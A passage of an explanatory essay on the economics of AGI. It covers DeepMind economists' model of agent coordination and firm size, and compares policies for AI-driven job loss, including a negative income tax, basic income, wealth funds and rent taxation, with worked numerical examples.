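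It's also uncertain how much the teamwork mattered, because OpenAI didn't report a comparison with the same number of agents working separately. In an interview that Imas and colleagues cite, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

### Coordination and the giant firm

Imas and colleagues nevertheless think coordination could finally transform the economy. Jacobs is not an author of this work, but he has written with Imas on economic policy. Imas also published an essay version, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), with Andrew Koh, an economist at DeepMind and Columbia University who wrote the earlier survey with Hadfield, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In announcing the project, Imas called the solo agent "the wrong economic object", because organisations, not individuals, compete in the economy.

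Their model separates competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. Greater competence makes a firm more productive at any size. Better coordination changes how large the firm can usefully become. In their worked example, the most productive size is

1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score of the firm's members. At a score of 0.75, the best size is 6 members. It is about 17 at a score of 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no limit, and a larger firm always produces more per member than a smaller one. In a big enough market, one giant AI firm takes over production.

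The model also shows why a mix of skills is valuable. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has an overall competence of 1.8, because the weaker skill limits the total. A writer with the opposite scores also gets 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each gets 5. Patchwork AGI relies on the same principle, but here it favors humans, because copies of one AI model have the same strengths and weaknesses and can't fill each other's gaps.

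In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues say agents may coordinate better than people partly because they can be copies of a single model. This is in tension with a patchwork's need for agents with different abilities, since agents that are more alike have less to offer each other. Different tools and scaffolding could supply some of the variety, but it isn't known whether they would supply enough.

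The model can't settle this because it includes only one type of AI, which rules out a patchwork of different AI systems. Imas and colleagues also stress that their scenarios are not forecasts and admit that the formula in their example is somewhat "ad hoc". Today's agents are far from the threshold; in research the paper cites, teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. The paper's most immediate prediction concerns pay. In the worked example, when AI first matches the average person, all 14 human workers keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, where 1 is the cost of running one AI copy.

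If they are right about the giant firm, the four layers would need a different emphasis. Market rules would have little effect on agents that worked for one company and never traded with outsiders. The limits on concentrated power, which Tomašev and colleagues include under regulation, would matter much more, as would safety standards for each agent and outside monitoring of what happened within the firm. But AI could also make it cheaper for separate firms to find each other and agree contracts, which would favour an open market. Which happens depends on whether AI lowers coordination costs faster within companies or between them.

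## Economic policy for a world with AGI

If AI takes over much of the work people do, people will need another source of income. Jacobs is researching how governments could provide it, and which policies they should prepare before they know how many jobs will be lost.

### DeepMind's economists

DeepMind was looking for economists well before Alex Imas arrived. An early advertisement, *Senior AI Economist*, was for someone in London to lead new research on "post-AGI economics", including the distribution of power and resources. In January, Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) reported that the company wanted a Chief AGI Economist, also in London. It is unclear whether Imas filled that post. By June 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him, Imas was a director at DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago.

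Imas joined to build a research programme on the economics of AGI. In October, Imas described *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay with Koh and Legg about coordination between agents, as the first in a series of projects "from our group". The policy essay with Jacobs was already online by then, so it may not be part of that series. Jacobs may be a member of Imas's group or may only have written with its director.

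The directors of the DeepMind Institute, which published both essays, are Legg, who is also managing editor; DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis; and James Manyika, who oversees research at Google. According to Constantin, the institute will publish outside researchers as well as Google's own, and its launch essay predicts that AI will "soon" close its remaining gaps with the human brain. That expectation explains why an AI laboratory would want economic policies ready in advance.

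*Economic Policy for AGI* is dated July, but it very probably became public in September, when the DeepMind Institute did. It was one of five essays on an early version of the institute's front page. Hassabis's essay had a note there saying it had first appeared on X, but the essay by Jacobs and Imas had no such note. The July date is most likely when someone created the essay's page in the publishing software.

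### An essay and a paper

The essay evaluates eleven policies. Jacobs and Imas organise their assessment under four headings:

- welfare and resilience
- agency and democratic empowerment
- feasibility and implementation
- durability across scenarios

These tests can conflict. A monthly payment from the government might protect people's welfare but leave them dependent on whoever sets the amount. Giving everyone a stake in AI companies might do more for their agency, but would be much harder to arrange. Durability matters because a policy designed for a brief rise in unemployment could fail if the jobs never came back.

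Including agency also continues a theme from Jacobs's writing on retraining, which looked beyond paid work. A policy that only replaced lost wages would not replace the other things people get from work, including some bargaining power.

DeepMind also has a broader research paper with the same title. It assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures across a range of possible disruptions, from a mild one in which workers need time to find new jobs to a "post-labour asymptote", a theoretical limit at which the economy hardly needs human work. The paper recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

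Industrial policy means government help for particular industries or places. Jacobs thinks retraining can't solve a shortage of good jobs, but industrial policy could address it if the subsidies went to work that still needed people. A government could also subsidise a factory or data centre that employed almost nobody, so the effect on jobs depends largely on what "targeted" means.

### How a negative income tax works

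The economist Milton Friedman popularised the negative income tax in the 1960s. The formula is

payment = G − t × income

where G is the amount someone with no income receives and t is the take-back rate, the share of each extra dollar earned that the government subtracts from the payment. Suppose G is $12,000 and t is 0.4.

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
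| $10,000 | $8,000 | $18,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

Work always pays, because a person keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar. Payments stop at G ÷ t, which is $30,000 here.

A government can't combine a generous minimum, a strong reward for work and a low cost. If it cut the take-back rate to 0.2, people would keep 80 cents of each dollar they earned, but payments would continue up to an income of $60,000 and go to many more people. If it raised the rate to 0.8, payments would stop at $15,000, but workers receiving them would keep only 20 cents of each dollar.

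In *A Welfare Analysis of the Negative Income Tax*, Mc Auliffe (2023) used data from two American experiments in the 1970s and found that the amount people work doesn't change in a straight line as the take-back rate rises, so a government couldn't assume that raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.6 would have the same effect as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5. The experiments took place when employers needed the workers. If AI did most of the work, it would matter less whether a payment discouraged some people from taking jobs and more whether the country could afford it.

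The scheme has another advantage if AI lowers pay before it destroys jobs, as Imas expects. Unemployment insurance generally doesn't help someone who stays in the same job at a lower wage. In the example above, a worker whose pay fell from $32,000 to $20,000 would start to receive $4,000 a year without Congress passing a new law.

### The policy governments would regret least

"Least regret" is a way to choose a policy when nobody knows which future is coming. In decision theory, a policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. Decision theorists choose the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest, though the paper may use the phrase more loosely.

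The scores below are invented to show how this works. Each is out of 10.

| Policy | Score if few jobs go | Score if most jobs go | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Universal basic income | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The negative income tax is nearly as good as the best policy in each future, though it is the best in neither, which plausibly explains its appeal. It would cost little while most people had decent wages, and payments would rise automatically if wages fell.

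But the result depends heavily on the scores. If the negative income tax scored 4 instead of 7 in the second future, its largest regret would be 5, and basic income would rank first. Adding a third future could change the order again.

The "phased" part of the recommendation helps with this, because a government wouldn't have to choose one permanent level of support. It could start with a guarantee of $6,000, which would reach zero at earnings of $15,000 under the same take-back rate, and increase the guarantee if jobs disappeared. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such changes. In its model, AI makes some workers more valuable and replaces others, and the government taxes the first group to protect the second group's income. The right tax rate depends on how productive AI is, and under some conditions it keeps rising throughout the transition,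 so a scheme with fixed rates would soon be out of date.

Phasing in the guarantee also has a drawback, because each increase would need political support, and the people who most needed the increase might have little influence by then. A government could reduce that risk by writing the increases into the original law, for example by linking the guarantee to the share of national income that goes to wages.

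### Can AI agents judge a policy?

The paper assesses policies using an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology", which means AI agents did at least part of the judging. The agents could have scored each policy as a panel of experts or played the workers and firms in a simulated economy. The word "evaluation" fits a panel better, but it matters which one was used because the two methods have different weaknesses.

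*The AI Economist* (2020) simulated tax policy using software agents that learned by trial and error how to earn money under four systems: no taxes, a version of the US federal schedule, a schedule from standard tax theory, and one designed by an AI system. All three tax schedules reduced productivity compared with no taxes, but the AI-designed one reduced it least and produced the most equal incomes. The simulated agents reproduced the familiar trade-off between equality and productivity, though real people may not respond to taxes as the agents did.

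*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), a newer simulation, is closer to Jacobs's subject. It tested a subsidy for low-income workers to learn AI skills in a simulated Chinese labour market. The subsidy narrowed the wage gap only to a limited extent. This weakly supports Jacobs's doubts about retraining, because the result depends on how the researchers represented training and hiring.

A panel of AI judges can apply the same questions to all 24 policies, spot objections a tired human might miss, and repeat the exercise with different assumptions. This helps identify policies that look bad under nearly every assumption. But the panel has no simulated economy to learn from, so its assessments rest on existing evidence and theory, and no country has run a national negative income tax during mass displacement by AI.

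Adding more judges may not help much either. If 100 judges made independent errors, their average would typically be off by a tenth as much as a single judge. But AI agents that run on the same model tend to share mistakes. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, the average of 100 agents would still be off by about 90% as much as one agent, so close agreement among them could look like much stronger evidence than it is.

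Researchers could have the agents predict the results of trials that are finished but unpublished, and compare their predictions with those of human economists. Past policies, such as the trials of retraining or the experiments of the 1970s, would make a less fair test because the models have probably read about the results. Repeating the exercise with models from several companies would show whether the ranking holds. Even accurate predictions would only show that the agents can predict the results of small programmes in an ordinary economy. For now, the case for a negative income tax rests more on its design than on the agents' assessment.

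### Basic income, shares and the existing welfare state

Universal basic income is the closest rival to a negative income tax, but the two can be equivalent. In *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, Chang, Han and Kim (2024) showed that a negative income tax can exactly reproduce a basic income if everyone pays the same rate of income tax.

Suppose the government gives everyone $12,000 and taxes all earnings at 40%. Someone who earns $10,000 pays $4,000 in tax and ends up $8,000 ahead, the same as under the negative income tax in the example. Someone who earns $50,000 pays $20,000 and ends up $8,000 behind. The negative income tax would match this if it taxed earnings above $30,000 at 40%. The basic income looks more expensive because the government pays people money and then taxes it back.

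The best argument for basic income is that the government can pay it without knowing what anyone earned last month, so people who suddenly lose their jobs don't have to wait or prove need. The economist Anton Korinek, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), describes it as an example of the new kinds of income, independent of work, that AGI might require. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on funding it through taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains.

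Knight also argues, less convincingly, that basic income would keep up demand for what companies sell. Money that companies stop paying in wages goes to owners or suppliers, or into lower prices, and most of it still gets spent or invested. A segment of Patel's interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell is titled "Why demand collapse is unlikely". Basic income would change who could buy things, which is a good enough reason to want it.

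Other proposals would give people capital instead of a payment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone were no longer enough, and favoured public wealth funds or a share of computing power for everyone. Trammell and Ho suggest in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a much larger share of income could go to owners of capital. The case for giving people capital is strongest if that happens, because a fixed payment might then fall behind the economy, while the value of a share would grow with it. Owners may also have a firmer legal claim than recipients of a benefit that the next government can cut.

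The problem is how much capital a fund would need. Paying each adult $12,000 a year from a 4% return would take $300,000 per person, or $78 trillion for the roughly 260 million adults in the United States. If AI raised the return to 10%, the fund would still need about $31 trillion. It would have to start early or take large stakes in companies, and it couldn't replace income support for people who lost their jobs next year.

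A third group of proposals relies on familiar programmes. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to support people who don't work, such as children and the elderly, and that more productive technology makes this "easier to implement, not harder". Existing programmes have staff, rules and a record of results, which a national negative income tax would lack. Bruenig's argument is good on resources but less convincing on timing. Unemployment insurance assumes that people had a job and will find another, so it would often miss graduates who never got a first one.

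Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combines the approaches according to how bad things get. In its "10% scenario", the priority is more unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular industries. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the options to consider would be basic income, public wealth funds and ways of sharing company equity. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) also sorts policies, into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Both are closer to Jacobs's phased strategy than to the usual argument between supporters of retraining and supporters of basic income.

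Public opinion may limit all of them. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey that gave people arguments for and against 79 economic policies. CSAIP, which does opinion research and policy design, warns that some policies large enough to address the problem face an "uphill battle" for support. Such a policy can be politically infeasible even if it passes the essay's durability test.

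### If wages can't pay for it

The most serious difficulty for a negative income tax is that it costs most when wages are lowest. If 100 adults each earn $40,000 and some lose their jobs, those people receive $12,000, and a new tax on the others' wages pays for it.

| People who lose their jobs | Cost | Remaining wages | Tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $120,000 | $3.6 million | 3.3% |
| 25 | $300,000 | $3 million | 10% |
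| 50 | $600,000 | $2 million | 30% |
| 75 | $900,000 | $1 million | 90% |

This is on top of existing taxes and assumes that nobody works less because of it. Beyond about 77 people, even taking all the remaining wages wouldn't be enough. Near the post-labour end of the paper's range, the negative income tax would need a source of revenue other than wages.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that as AI reduces labour's share of income, governments should tax economic rents where they can. A rent is any return above the minimum an investor needed to make the investment worthwhile. If a company would have built a data centre for an 8% return and the data centre earns 20%, the extra 12 percentage points are a rent. The government could tax some of that rent without stopping the project, but taxing the first 8% might prevent it.

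In AI, it is hard to tell economic rent from a return on risk. Investors may fund ten laboratories in the hope that one succeeds, so the winner's huge profit partly compensates them for the risk that the others fail. A tax that treated all of that profit as rent would discourage investment. But if a few companies gained lasting control of AGI, much of their profit probably would be rent, and taxing it would be the natural way to fund income support.

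A national tax would also do little for much of the world. Korinek warns that AI could greatly increase inequality between countries. A country that lost its customer-service jobs to AI systems owned in California might have many people who qualified for a negative income tax but very few profits to tax to fund it.

Ownership affects power as well as revenue. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, which lists Jacobs as a contributor, warns that concentrated wealth could weaken workers' bargaining power, and proposes changes to corporate governance as well as taxes. No essay by Jacobs for the series has been found, so the listing alone doesn't show that he supports its proposals. His work with Imas emphasizes agency, which suggests that he shares at least some of the concern.

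### Economists on the payroll

Google could end up paying for many of these policies, and it employs Jacobs and Imas to assess them. An AI company has an interest in how governments tax profits, and in whether they compensate people for disruption or try to slow it down. Even if nobody falsifies a result, that interest can affect which questions economists choose, which results they publish, and how favorably they describe a policy that would cost their employer money.

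In its disclaimer, the institute calls its essays "conversation starters" that reflect their authors' ideas rather than Google's official view. The institute is not independent, however, since senior people at Google and DeepMind direct it and Legg manages what it publishes.

Some evidence weighs against a simple account of company influence. Jacobs has argued that retraining won't be enough, even though it is a convenient answer for AI companies because it puts much of the burden of adjustment on workers and public programmes. Legg told the Financial Times that Amodei's call to slow the release of new models was "worth considering", so the subject isn't forbidden. Imas's professorship also offers a career outside the company.

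Other companies do similar work. Anthropic has published nine categories of economic policy ideas but says it doesn't know which will prove best. Academic economists are studying the same problem, for example in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). Readers can compare the economists' conclusions with DeepMind's, particularly on taxing AI profits, where Google has most at stake.

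The best protection for Jacobs's own research would be to let outsiders repeat it. They would need the agents' instructions, the models, the scores for all 24 policies and the assumptions about each future. They could then check whether the negative income tax still ranked first if they used another company's models to score the policies, or if they assumed that a tax on AI companies would be easier to collect.
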